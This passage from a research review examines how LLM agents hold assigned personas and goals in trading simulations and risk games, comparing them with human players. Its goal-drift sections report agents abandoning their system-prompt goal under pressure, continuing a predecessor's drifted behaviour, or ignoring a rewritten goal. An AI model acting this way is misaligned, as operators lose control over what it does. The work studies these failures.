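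With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the aggressive investor's average distance from its target of 20 per cent cash rose from 0.188 to 0.300, which means it sometimes held too little of the asset. Even with no cash, it would have been only 0.2 from the target, so to average 0.300 it must sometimes have had at least half of its money in cash. A possible explanation is that the reminder and the target are based on different ideas of aggressive investing. The target requires the agent to stay 80 per cent invested, but the reminder links buying and selling to trends. A flat market has only brief, accidental trends, so an agent that obeys the reminder will keep moving in and out.

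The same reminders made the agent sound more like its persona. Safder and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the three investors from their written reasons. In a smaller experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, daily reminders raised the probability the classifier assigned to the aggressive investor from 49.5 to 93.5 per cent. Over the same runs, the distance from the cash target grew from 0.202 to 0.329, so anyone judging the reminders by the agent's explanations alone would have wrongly concluded that they worked.

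Reminders helped in the ADHD experiment by Leins and colleagues, where the reminder and the judges' scale referred to the same symptoms. The trading results show what can happen when a reminder emphasises one part of a persona but the situation requires another.

### Does the gap show decay?

Safder and colleagues attribute the difference between agents with and without reminders to *mandate salience decay*, in which the persona instruction gradually loses influence as market information accumulates. Their main evidence comes from the crash, where the gap in drawdown between the two groups was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the run as in the first. They argue that a fixed difference in risk appetite would have produced a constant gap.

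Simple arithmetic shows otherwise. Suppose that one investor puts 20 per cent of their money in cash, another puts 40 per cent in cash, and neither ever trades again:

| Fall in price since the start | Loss with 20% in cash | Loss with 40% in cash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
| 20% | 16% | 12% | 4 points |
| 30% | 24% | 18% | 6 points |
| 40% | 32% | 24% | 8 points |

The gap quadruples even though neither investor trades. Drawdown measures the loss from an earlier peak, so it grows as the market falls, and any difference in the cash they hold is multiplied by a larger price drop.

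The quarterly figures in *FinPersona-Bench* are cumulative in this sense, and the published crash settings allow a rough check. The value falls by 12 units over the first 80 days, and the price then drops to about 92 per cent of the value. Suppose the price starts at 100 and the value stays at 88 after the decline. The price is then down 7.5 per cent on day 50 and about 19 per cent in the last quarter. If the difference in cash stays constant, the gap at the end of the run is about 2.5 times the gap on day 50. If each quarterly figure is instead an average over the days in that quarter, the first figure is much smaller and the gap grows about fivefold. The reported factor of 4.4 lies between these two results, so it is not evidence that the agents changed.

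Drawdown is also a poor measure of panic selling, which is what Safder and colleagues take it to show. Their formula for the value of the portfolio is:

W_t = C_t · W_0 + (1 − C_t) · W_0 · (P_t / P_0)

W_0 is the starting capital, P_0 the starting price and P_t the current price. A fully invested agent loses 20 per cent of its capital if the price falls by 20 per cent. If the agent then sells everything in a panic, C_t becomes 1 and the formula returns the full starting capital, erasing the loss. Even with ordinary bookkeeping, an agent that sells early in a long decline loses less than one that stays invested. The larger losses of the agents without reminders are easier to explain by larger holdings than by panic selling. In the flat market, where the researchers reported cash directly, those agents kept an average of 35.6 per cent in cash, against 49.4 per cent for the agents with reminders.

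#### What the agent sees each day

Accumulating context can cause decay only if earlier material stays in the agent's prompt. Safder and colleagues describe the agent without reminders as "stateless", meaning that its input consists of the system prompt and the current day's observation. They list the observation's contents, which include the price, 20- and 50-day averages, momentum and volume measures, the price-to-earnings ratio and the news score, but no earlier decisions, reasons or conversation. One agent's explanation cites the exact value of its holdings, so the prompt apparently also contains the current portfolio.

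Luz de Araujo and colleagues treat each reply as depending on the persona p, the history h and the new message u, but this agent has no h. Its prompt on day 200 is about as long as on day 1, and the persona instruction is just as close to the point where the model starts to write. Elsewhere the researchers who ran the simulation write that the system prompt comes only once, at the start of a session, which would suit a continuing conversation. But if the software worked as their equations describe, no accumulating text could have weakened the instruction.

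A stateless agent can still move away from its target over time, because its purchases remain in the portfolio. For example, a cautious agent might start with all its money in cash and invest a tenth of its remaining cash every 20 days, each time triggered by a random blip in the indicators. Its cash would fall to 90, 81 and then 73 per cent, and its distance from the target would grow steadily, although it followed the same rule throughout. This might explain why agents without reminders kept a stable score for the first half of the flat market and then moved away from their targets. A faded persona would cause the customer the same problem, since savings that should be safe end up in the market either way, but the remedy would differ. Restoring the portfolio of day 1 would restore the behaviour of day 1 in an agent that follows a fixed rule, but not in one whose persona has faded.

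#### A mismatch from early on

The largest errors in the flat market look more like a persistently wrong allocation than gradual drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing the cautious investor without reminders, missed its target by 0.903 on average, so it held an average of less than 10 per cent of the portfolio in cash. At that average, it cannot have held at least half of its money in cash on more than 38 of the 200 days. Daily reminders raised the average cash share to only 27 per cent.

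The prompt may be partly responsible, because the persona descriptions do not mention the cash target. The cautious investor has a very low appetite for risk but also likes index funds, bonds and well-established companies, and is building a nest egg. A person like that would probably hold some investments. In a separate test, Safder and colleagues replaced the personality description with a two-sentence instruction that included the target. As cautious investors, all three models tested kept exactly 100 per cent in cash for the full 200 days, with or without reminders. However, the agents received the whole prompt afresh every day, so they had little chance to lose track of the instruction.

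#### The placebo control

Any extra text at the end of a prompt might affect the model's choices. To rule this out, Safder and colleagues replaced the reminder with a legal notice of the same length, to the effect that the simulation was for research and past performance guarantees nothing. They tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the flat market, with five runs for each investor:

| Investor | No reminder | Legal notice | Reminder |
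|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 |
| Cautious | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 |
| Balanced | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 |

The notice made adherence slightly worse for every investor, whereas the reminder had large effects in opposite directions for different investors. The content of the reminder therefore matters, at least for this model in this market. The comparison is not evidence about the crash. It also cannot show whether adherence decayed, because it uses averages over the whole run.

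It also does not establish that the reminder worked by refreshing an instruction the agent already had. In the published prompts, the system prompt combines a personality description with a few lines on investing, and the order to chase big wins appears only in the reminder. Safder and colleagues write that agents without reminders receive their mandate once, at the beginning, but the lines on investing are much milder than the reminder and describe a trader who takes "calculated risks". The reminded agents may have been following a new and stronger instruction. Putting the reminder's exact words in every agent's system prompt, and repeating them for only half of the agents, would distinguish between the two explanations.

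### Repeated runs in THEATRON

In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether runs of the same persona resemble one another more than they resemble runs of other personas. Their agents traded either Apple or Tesla shares in a replay of 102 days of the real market, from January to May 2025. The agents received the actual prices, news summaries and extracts from company filings.

The three personas came from research on investors' typical mistakes. The overconfident trader trusts its own signals and trades too much, the loss-averse trader feels losses more keenly than equal gains, and the herding trader follows the crowd. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B each played all three. The prompt contained the persona's description alone, with a worked example, or with an instruction to reason step by step. Five runs of every combination produced 360 sequences of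 decisions, which the researchers call trajectories.

Every decision is a one-day bet with the return:

r_t = g(a_t) · ln(c_{t+1} / c_t)

Here c_t is the price on day t, and g(a_t) is +1 for buying, 0 for holding and −1 for selling. Buying makes a gain if the price rises by the next day, selling makes a gain if it falls, and holding takes no position. The position then resets, so purchases cannot accumulate as they can in *FinPersona-Bench*. The next day's prompt contains the agent's last action, its return and the running total, but no earlier history. *THEATRON* therefore also tests a long series of decisions with a short context.

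#### The distance ratio and action entropy

To compare two runs, Wang and colleagues calculate a distance in two ways. One is the share of days on which the runs chose different actions. The other is the average gap between their curves of cumulative return. They then divide the average distance between runs of different personas by the average distance between runs of the same persona:

B/W = D_between / D_within

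If runs of different personas differ on 60 days out of 100, and runs of the same persona differ on 20, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that changing the persona makes no more difference than repeating the run. The ratio for actions can differ from the ratio for returns, because a single different choice before a large price move shifts the return curve on every later day. With the description alone, GPT-5.4-mini trading Apple shares had a ratio of 2.89 for actions but only 1.21 for returns.

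The second measure, *action entropy*, describes how varied the choices in one run are:

H = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a)

π(a) is the share of days on which the agent chose action a. An agent that always does the same thing scores 0, and one that buys, holds and sells equally often scores about 1.10, the maximum.

#### Collapse and noise

The descriptions alone made agents behave differently from the same model without a persona in all 24 combinations of model, share and persona. Without a persona, GPT-5.4-mini stayed out of the market on 90 per cent of days when trading Apple. Overconfident agents bet more often, by 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points. Herding agents were 32.3 to 66.7 points more likely to bet in the direction of the latest price change.

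Some of these personas were very crude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an overconfident trader, bought Tesla on all 102 days in all five runs, whether the price had risen or fallen, and lost 9.05 per cent each time. This is *action collapse*, in which a persona is reduced to repeating one action whatever the situation. Gemini's trades did not depend on the evidence, unlike those of a real overconfident trader, who misjudges it.

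Collapse can raise the distance ratio, so a benchmark that reported only the ratio could give a higher score to an agent that ignores the market. Suppose that runs of different personas differ on 60 days out of 100, and runs of the same persona differ on 20, for each of three personas. If one persona collapses and its runs become identical, the average distance within personas falls from 20 to 13.3. The distance between personas is unchanged, so the ratio rises from 3 to 4.5. In a subset of 20 conditions, Wang and colleagues found that lower entropy tended to go with a higher ratio for returns (a correlation of −0.72).

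Identical runs can occur without collapse. In a later test on Apple shares, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a herding trader also made the same sequence of choices five times, but those choices followed the price up and down, as its persona description requires. Action entropy separates the two cases because it is zero for constant buying and positive for a changing sequence. Checking what the agent did after price rises and falls then shows whether its choices fit the persona.

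Other agents varied so much between runs that it is hard to say what their persona was. GPT-5.4-mini, as an overconfident trader in Apple shares, finished one run with a gain of 11.7 per cent and another with a loss of 27.3 per cent, a spread of 39 percentage points under identical conditions. Wang and colleagues call this noisy policy switching and suggest that the model does not preserve a stable policy over time. The spread is evidence that runs differ, but it doesn't establish that the policy changed within any run. An agent that chose its trades by tossing a coin every morning would have the same policy throughout, and its runs would still diverge. To find drift, the researchers would have had to compare early decisions with late ones in similar market conditions.

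#### The loss-averse trader

Loss aversion offers the most direct test of whether a persona responds to gains and losses. Wang and colleagues measured how much more often an agent stayed out of the market after losing money than after making money, using the same model with and without a persona. The persona changed this difference in the expected direction in only two of the eight combinations of model and share, and its effect was not statistically significant in any of the eight.

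With only five runs, the test could not have produced a significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05. It reverses the sign of each run's result in every possible way and counts how often the outcome is at least as extreme as the real one. Five runs give 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Five of the eight combinations reached that minimum, all in the unexpected direction. In every one of those runs, the loss-averse agent was less inclined to stay out after a loss than a model with no persona. With more runs, the finding might have been a reversed reaction to losses rather than a missing one.

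Whether such a reaction contradicts the persona depends on what the agent thinks selling means. The persona description mentions leaving positions early, but in this market positions do not carry over to the next day, and selling is a new bet that the price will fall. The basic prompt does not explain this. An agent that sells after a loss may be trying to close a position, which the measure would count as a failure to be loss-averse. The models interpreted the description differently from one another. In the later Apple test, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-mini as loss-averse traders held on 95.0 and 93.3 per cent of days, while Qwen3-14B sold on 77.4 per cent.

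#### Attempts to improve the personas

Neither a worked example nor step-by-step reasoning consistently prevented collapse or reduced the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,202 examples of what each trader should do. The trained model then held every day when acting as a loss-averse trader. It learned this from the examples, which a larger model had labelled "hold" in 813 of the 816 cases for this persona.

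The differences between personas reappeared with a biotechnology share and in a second period for Apple, when the price rose by 30.5 per cent, after falling by 17.4 per cent in the first. They also mostly persisted when the persona descriptions were reworded. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the overconfident persona, bought every day in the second Apple period. Buying every day loses money in the first period and makes money in the second, so profit does not measure how well an agent plays its persona. Neither *THEATRON* nor *FinPersona-Bench* had people of the described types trade in the same markets, so it remains unclear how realistic even the better agents are.

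### How goals drift when the history grows

Two further studies gave trading agents a goal instead of a persona. A *goal* is an outcome the agent should bring about, such as low carbon emissions, while a persona is a characteristic way of choosing. A cautious and a reckless fund manager can pursue the same goal, and a cautious manager can stay cautious when the employer's goal changes from profit to low emissions, so goal drift and persona drift are different failures. But goals and assigned personas both usually depend on an instruction in the system prompt. In these studies, unlike in the two persona benchmarks, the context also grew with every step.

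#### Returning to an original goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now old models, as managers of a fictional investment fund. In the main experiment, the system prompt made low emissions the overall goal but told the agent to pursue profit first, as a step towards it. When the fund reached a set size, after 2 to 64 simulated quarters, the agent had to notice, sell its high-emission shares and invest in clean ones. The researchers designed the market so that no share served both goals.

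They measured two kinds of drift. Drift through action is how much less of its available budget the agent invests in line with its goal than in a baseline run, where it had only that goal and started with an empty portfolio. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into clean shares in the baseline and 60 per cent after the profit phase, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the excess of high-emission shares the agent still holds at the end.

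For every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drift became substantial as the profit phase grew longer. GPT-4o mini drifted considerably after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs. It drifted noticeably only through inaction, after the longest profit phase, when the fund's stakeholders were also pressing it by email to put profit first. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Agents bought the right shares more readily than they sold the wrong ones.

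A longer profit phase leaves the agent with a longer history and a more complicated portfolio. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues cleared the context at the end of the phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the phase, so the growing portfolio could not account for the trend. *FinPersona-Bench* has no such control.

The amount of text was not the main cause either, because most drift scores fell substantially when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of actions in their context, and tested this by replacing the agents' earlier outputs with random strings. Drift grew with the number of such examples, and the models that had drifted most before tended to drift most again. Most of these correlations were not statistically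 significant, and they call the evidence suggestive.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent which goal it was generally following, and the answers matched the behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs when it was also under pressure. In the ADHD experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, however, self-reports stayed the same while behaviour changed. The wording of the question may explain the difference, because an agent asked what it is "generally following" could summarise its recent actions instead of its prompt.

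#### Taking over another agent's history

An earlier version of the study, *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), advised against using its test to compare future models, because the best model tested already hardly drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) also found little drift in newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the agents profit as their goal and sent them messages about environmental damage for 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, which they had kept for comparison, drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

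The newer models did much worse when they continued another model's run. Menon and colleagues took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps, with the same system prompt and under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both been stable before, generally moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a harder version, the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal of low emissions for 32 steps and then traded for another ten. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal within the next ten steps.

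The score in this study describes the portfolio at each step:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 · (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total

B_system is the amount invested in shares that serve the goal, B_misaligned the amount invested in shares that serve the competing one, and B_total the whole budget. A fund with three quarters of its money in the right shares and one quarter in the wrong ones scores 0.25. Unlike a cumulative score, this one can return to zero as soon as the agent corrects its portfolio. But the new model takes over the old portfolio along with the history, so the score stays the same if it does nothing. In the harder version, most models recognised the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but did not sell the environmental ones. Arike and colleagues found the same drift through inaction in older models.

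Unclear instructions explain some of this behaviour. GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal only when the system prompt specified that the budget included shares the fund already owned. Without that sentence, an agent that left those shares alone may simply have understood its task more narrowly.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model's history could outweigh a new instruction. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, they rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. History had a similar effect on the personal agent "Paul", whose persona could persist for a while without its instruction. A firm that moves a running agent to a new model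 or edits its system prompt halfway through a task therefore can't assume that the agent will follow the instruction rather than continue the behaviour in its history.

The task also affects how much drift a model inherits. In a second simulation, agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. Their instructions were to put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths pressured them to prioritise by medical need. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. An agent can also correct a whole queue in one step, whereas a fund manager has to identify and sell each unsuitable holding.

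Resistance to goal drift may not predict resistance to persona drift. GPT-5.1 was the most reliable model in the trading tests, but in the experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues its high-intensity persona faded far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, often failed to return to the goal after taking over a drifted run. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a model that is good at identifying and following the instruction that applies will not necessarily maintain a persona that nobody has mentioned since the first message.

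## Games of risk played by models and by people

Unlike the trading benchmarks, some studies give models a task that people have already been tested on. A fair comparison has to cover more than the average choice. Suppose people in a repeated game take the risky option in half of all rounds, mostly just after an opponent has done so, and some people take it far more often than others. Agents that tossed a coin in every round would match the average, but they would vary too little from one another and would not react to the opponent.

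A wrong reaction can be a level error even if it takes many rounds to observe. For example, an agent that ignores its opponent from the first round to the last has not drifted.

### Foraging near a predator

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used a task that 764 people had completed in an earlier experiment. Players look for food at one of nine locations on a line that leads towards a predator. Food at location 1 earns 1 point, food at location 2 earns 4, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. Players lose 10 points if the predator attacks. Attacks are more likely closer to the predator, and one of the two predators is more dangerous. Players have to learn the odds from experience.

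Each player forages alone for 120 rounds and then with a partner for 60. In the paired rounds, each player predicts the other's choice and privately chooses a location. The pair goes to the midpoint, and both receive the same gain or loss. They then see each other's choices, and each says how much of the credit or blame is their own.

#### Variety with and without personas

The researchers first ran 100 agents without a persona, all on the model Llama 3.3 70B. In the second half of the solo rounds, these agents chose location 4.26 on average, while people chose 4.94. To estimate each player's attitude to risk, Okada and colleagues fitted a formula for the value of a location x:

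Q(x) = V(x) · r(x)^θ − (1 − V(x)) · 10^θ

V(x) is the player's current estimate of the chance of not being attacked at location x, r(x) is the reward there, and θ is the player's attitude to risk. A player with θ = 1 cares only about the average payoff. When θ is below 1, large rewards count for less than their face value. Suppose location 3 is safe 80 per cent of the time and location 7 only 40 per cent. With θ = 1, the locations are worth 5.2 and 13.6, so the player goes to location 7. With θ = 0.33, they are worth 1.2 and 0.2, so the player prefers location 3.

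The agents' average θ was slightly lower than people's (0.65 compared with 0.74). The agents' attitudes to risk also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.33 for people.

To restore the missing variety, the researchers tried out eight short persona texts, with 50 agents for each. With the two texts that told agents to avoid risk, every agent chose location 1 in every round, the same action collapse that some personas had caused in the trading simulations. The researchers dropped both and, for the "averse" persona, used a text that recommends the choice with the highest average payoff and tells the agent to weigh gains and losses evenly. An agent that followed this text exactly would have a θ of 1, but these agents averaged 0.33. They behaved cautiously without being told to, so the experiment does not test how an agent with a truly cautious persona deals with a bold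 partner.

In the main experiment, each of the 800 agents had the averse, neutral or risky text. Their average locations now varied more than people's, with a standard deviation of 1.89 against 1.36. Most of this variation came from differences between the three texts. Among agents with the same text, the standard deviation was between 0.52 and 0.88. The overall spread also depended on how many agents the researchers assigned to each persona, and half had the risky text.

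#### Who gave way

In both populations, partners moved towards each other when they began to forage together. The figures below, calculated from the published regression, show how many locations each partner moved on average.

| Member of the pair | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Bolder | 0.54 | 0.36 |

In human pairs the bolder partner adjusted more to the other, whereas in agent pairs the more cautious one did. Higher earnings may explain part of this difference. Agents with the averse persona earned 7.7 points a round alone, while members of a risky–averse pair earned 15.9 each. A cautious agent with a bold partner also learned how often the predator attacked at more distant locations, which it would rarely have found out alone. It may therefore have moved forward because of this information and not to accommodate its partner.

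The researchers tested this by fitting three models of choice to each player's decisions. In one model, players give weight to the location they expect their partner to choose. This model fitted best for 68 per cent of people but only 53 per cent of agents. The estimated weight was zero or negative for 42 per cent of agents, compared with 22 per cent of people.

The clearest difference was in how players moved from one round to the next. Okada and colleagues estimated how a player's next step depended on what had just happened. A negative estimate means a step back from the predator.

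| What had just happened | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| The player was one location ahead of the partner | −0.371 | −0.076 |
| The partner had moved forward by one location | −0.147 | −0.016 |
| The predator had attacked | −0.357 | −0.038 |

A person two locations ahead of their partner would therefore move back by about 0.74 of a location, and an agent by about 0.15. Both populations ended up closer together. People kept adjusting to each other's moves, but the agents' response to their partner's last step was too small to distinguish from zero.

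The weak reaction to attacks is unlike human behaviour, but it isn't necessarily poor reasoning. The agents' prompt included a statement that a single outcome reveals very little and a table of every earlier round. After 60 or more encounters with the same predator, one more attack hardly changes the estimated odds. A person who relies on memory may give the latest attack too much weight.

Agents also divided responsibility more evenly than people did. They chose "equally both of us" in 74 per cent of rounds, and a typical agent used about two of the five possible answers, while people used four. After an attack, a person who had chosen the safer location accepted 30 per cent of the blame on average, while an agent that had done so accepted 43 per cent.

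All these results describe level errors. The step-by-step figures are averages over the paired rounds, so they do not show whether the agents' reactions weakened during the game. Personas also had little chance to fade, because every call repeated the persona and the full history, and even the longest prompt had only about 6,200 tokens.

### A race between safety and speed

The second direct comparison concerns a game about competing companies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play it online. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then gave it to language models. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choice also brings an immediate payoff:

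| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, it ends after each round with a probability of 20 per cent, which makes nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead wins 100 points, and a tie splits the prize. A winner, or a company that ties, may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The probability is:

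q = p_max · n_U / T

Here n_U is the number of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, T is the total number of rounds, and p_max is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. The loser does not face this risk and keeps its round payoffs.

Even in the most dangerous version of the game, taking a small risk can raise a company's average score. If two companies choose Safe for nine rounds, each finishes with 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points. It also has a 10 per cent chance of losing them all, so its average result is 99.4. If both choose Unsafe throughout, their average falls to 6.8. A good choice therefore depends heavily on what the opponent is likely to do.

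#### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would take fewer risks when p_max was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no difference, and a measure of risk preference taken before the game did not predict how people played. They then looked for other patterns and found that the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

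The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. People who had fallen behind after both sides chose Safe were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers caution that they show associations, not causes.

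#### Matching an average and matching a reaction

Pham and colleagues compared about 340 people with seven models, each of which played against copies of itself. To study how players reacted, they trained a separate statistical predictor on each population's choices. Each predictor used five facts known before the choice: the player's last move, the opponent's last move, the gap between them, the risk level and the round number. The last column below gives the share of the predictor's output that depended on the opponent's last move.

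| Players | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Weight of opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano took risks almost exactly as often as people did, but its next choice was only weakly related to the opponent's last move. Claude Sonnet 5's choices were about as closely related to the opponent's last move as people's were, but it took risks less than half as often as people did. Which model seems more human therefore depends on whether we compare average risk-taking or reactions to the opponent.

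The weights have no sign, so a player who always did the opposite of its opponent could get as high a weight as one who copied it. They also describe how the predictor used the facts, even if it predicted poorly. For people, its balanced accuracy was only 54 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

For Claude Opus 5, the opponent's last move had a weight of 43 per cent, close to the human figure, but the model was responding to the risk level. It chose Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy that followed the same rule, so the opponent's moves also depended on the risk level. A researcher could separate the two influences by pairing the model with a scripted opponent whose moves do not depend on the risk.

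People also played in more varied ways. A clustering program grouped players by their first five rounds and found eleven recurring patterns, leaving 13 per cent of players unassigned. People showed all eleven patterns, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them and 95 per cent of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three.

How much variety to expect from a single model is debatable, since sixty runs of it may be more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. But if a researcher uses those runs as a sample of the population, the lack of variety becomes an error, because the simulated group will look far more uniform than the real one.

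#### A measured trait and a repeated instruction

Pham and colleagues varied the models' attitude to risk by adding a description of the company's executive to every prompt. The descriptions had six levels, adapted from the gambling task used to measure people's risk preference. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and by 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The increases for five other models fell between these two.

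Among people, measured risk preference had almost no correlation with Unsafe choices (−0.015, n = 341). Average risk-taking was between 49 and 62 per cent at all six levels of measured preference.

Pham and colleagues warn that the human score and the model's persona are different variables. The score describes a person before the game, while the persona is an instruction repeated to the model before every choice. The persona's strong effect therefore does not show that the model has a risk preference of its own. A closer comparison would be to tell people to play as a daring or careful executive, or to test whether the gambling choices of a model without a persona predict its play in the race.

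The contrast still matters to anyone who uses personas to represent real groups. If a simulation used a risk-loving persona to stand for people who scored high on the gambling task, its two groups would behave very differently, while the real groups would behave almost the same. This would be a level error in the strength of a trait. The human result may partly reflect the weakness of a short test, but Okada and colleagues note that correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20 in people. Even a correlation of 0.20 would be much weaker than the near-total switch that the persona caused in some models.

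A strong persona can also almost fix a model's choices, so that its position in a race hardly affects them. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5.4-nano with a low-risk persona chose Unsafe in at most 3.3 per cent of decisions, whether it was leading, in the middle or last. With a high-risk persona, it did so in at least 99.3 per cent.

GPT-5-nano appeared to react to its position differently depending on its persona. Without a persona, it chose Unsafe in 33 per cent of decisions when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. With a high-risk persona, it chose Unsafe in 50 per cent of decisions when it was last and 63 per cent when it was leading. This reversal may be weak evidence of how the model reacts to being ahead, because Unsafe choices move a company forward faster, so companies that choose Unsafe more often are more likely to be in the lead.

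#### Whether the models could follow the game

An agent that can't work out the consequences of its choices may produce a plausible sequence of moves for the wrong reasons. Pham and colleagues therefore tested a model's understanding of the game with 685 answers to questions about it:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Score the end of a race | 53.3% |
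| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model, Qwen2.5-7B, could state the rules but could not reliably apply them. It is older and much smaller than most of the models compared with people, so the results do not show that Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.4-nano made the same mistakes. The prompts in the race also gave the current state in every round, so agents did not need to reconstruct it. They still had to calculate the expected payoff. How well people did this is also unknown, because they did not take the same test.

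Changes in presentation also affected play. When players saw a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, with no new rules, the share of Unsafe choices was 60.8 per cent, compared with 52.0 per cent without the card, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Only 3.3 per cent of first-round choices changed. Most of the difference came later, as early changes altered the situations that players faced. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game changed the agents' choices when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. These results make it risky to attribute a model's play to its persona without trying the game in more than one wording.

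### Human biases in route choice

Other experiments are more favourable to simulated people. In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to simulate 3,000 travellers, 300 for each of ten profiles, such as a retired worker on the way to hospital or a video blogger visiting locations. Each traveller chose between a reliable route and a variable one with the same average travel time. For five profiles, both routes met the deadline and arriving earlier brought a reward. For the other five, travellers could at best arrive on time, and lateness carried a penalty.

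Between 63 and 68 per cent of simulated travellers chose the reliable route in the first five cases, but only 25 to 48 per cent did in the others. People show the same reversal in many experiments, where they tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. Han and colleagues fitted a standard psychological model of risky choice to the simulated travellers' decisions and used it to predict the choices of real travellers in an earlier study. Its total error was 0.068, compared with 0.081 when the same model was fitted to data from the real travellers.

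Some of this behaviour came from the prompts, in which risk-averse travellers were told to prioritise reliable routes and risk-seeking ones to prefer routes that might be faster. In all five cases with gains, three profiles always chose the reliable route and two others never did. A realistic average therefore came partly from mixing very uniform groups in suitable proportions.

The reversal is harder to explain as obedience, because the persona did not always lead to the same choice. The retired worker always chose the reliable route when there was something to gain, but only 17 per cent of the time when that route was certain to be late.

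Han and colleagues also report *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss weighs more than an equal gain, with an estimated ratio of 1.43. The design does not test this directly, because none of the ten cases used for the estimate offered a route with both possible gains and possible losses. In their formula, the ratio controls how sharply travellers distinguish between two losing routes. The travellers made independent choices with no history, so the experiment measures the level of behaviour but does not test for drift.

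### Markets and shared funds over many rounds

Two studies follow models and people over a longer series of decisions. The more encouraging one, though it used models that are now old, is by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* They recreated an experiment in which six people forecast a price for 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. The average forecast, p̄, itself determined the price, p, in one of two ways:

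Positive feedback: p = (20/21) · (p̄ + 3) + noise

Negative feedback: p = (20/21) · (123 − p̄) + noise

In both markets, an average forecast of 60 produces a price of about 60. But if the average forecast is 80, the price is about 79 in the first market and 41 in the second. The first resembles a share market, where optimism pushes prices up. The second resembles farming, where farmers who expect a high price produce too much and drive the price down.

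People followed price trends in the first market but not in the second. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested in spring 2024, did the same. GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people did, while GPT-3.5 followed them more strongly than people did. With negative feedback, people usually reached a stable price within ten periods and GPT-4 within ten to fifteen. As in the race, the agents differed less from one another than people did.

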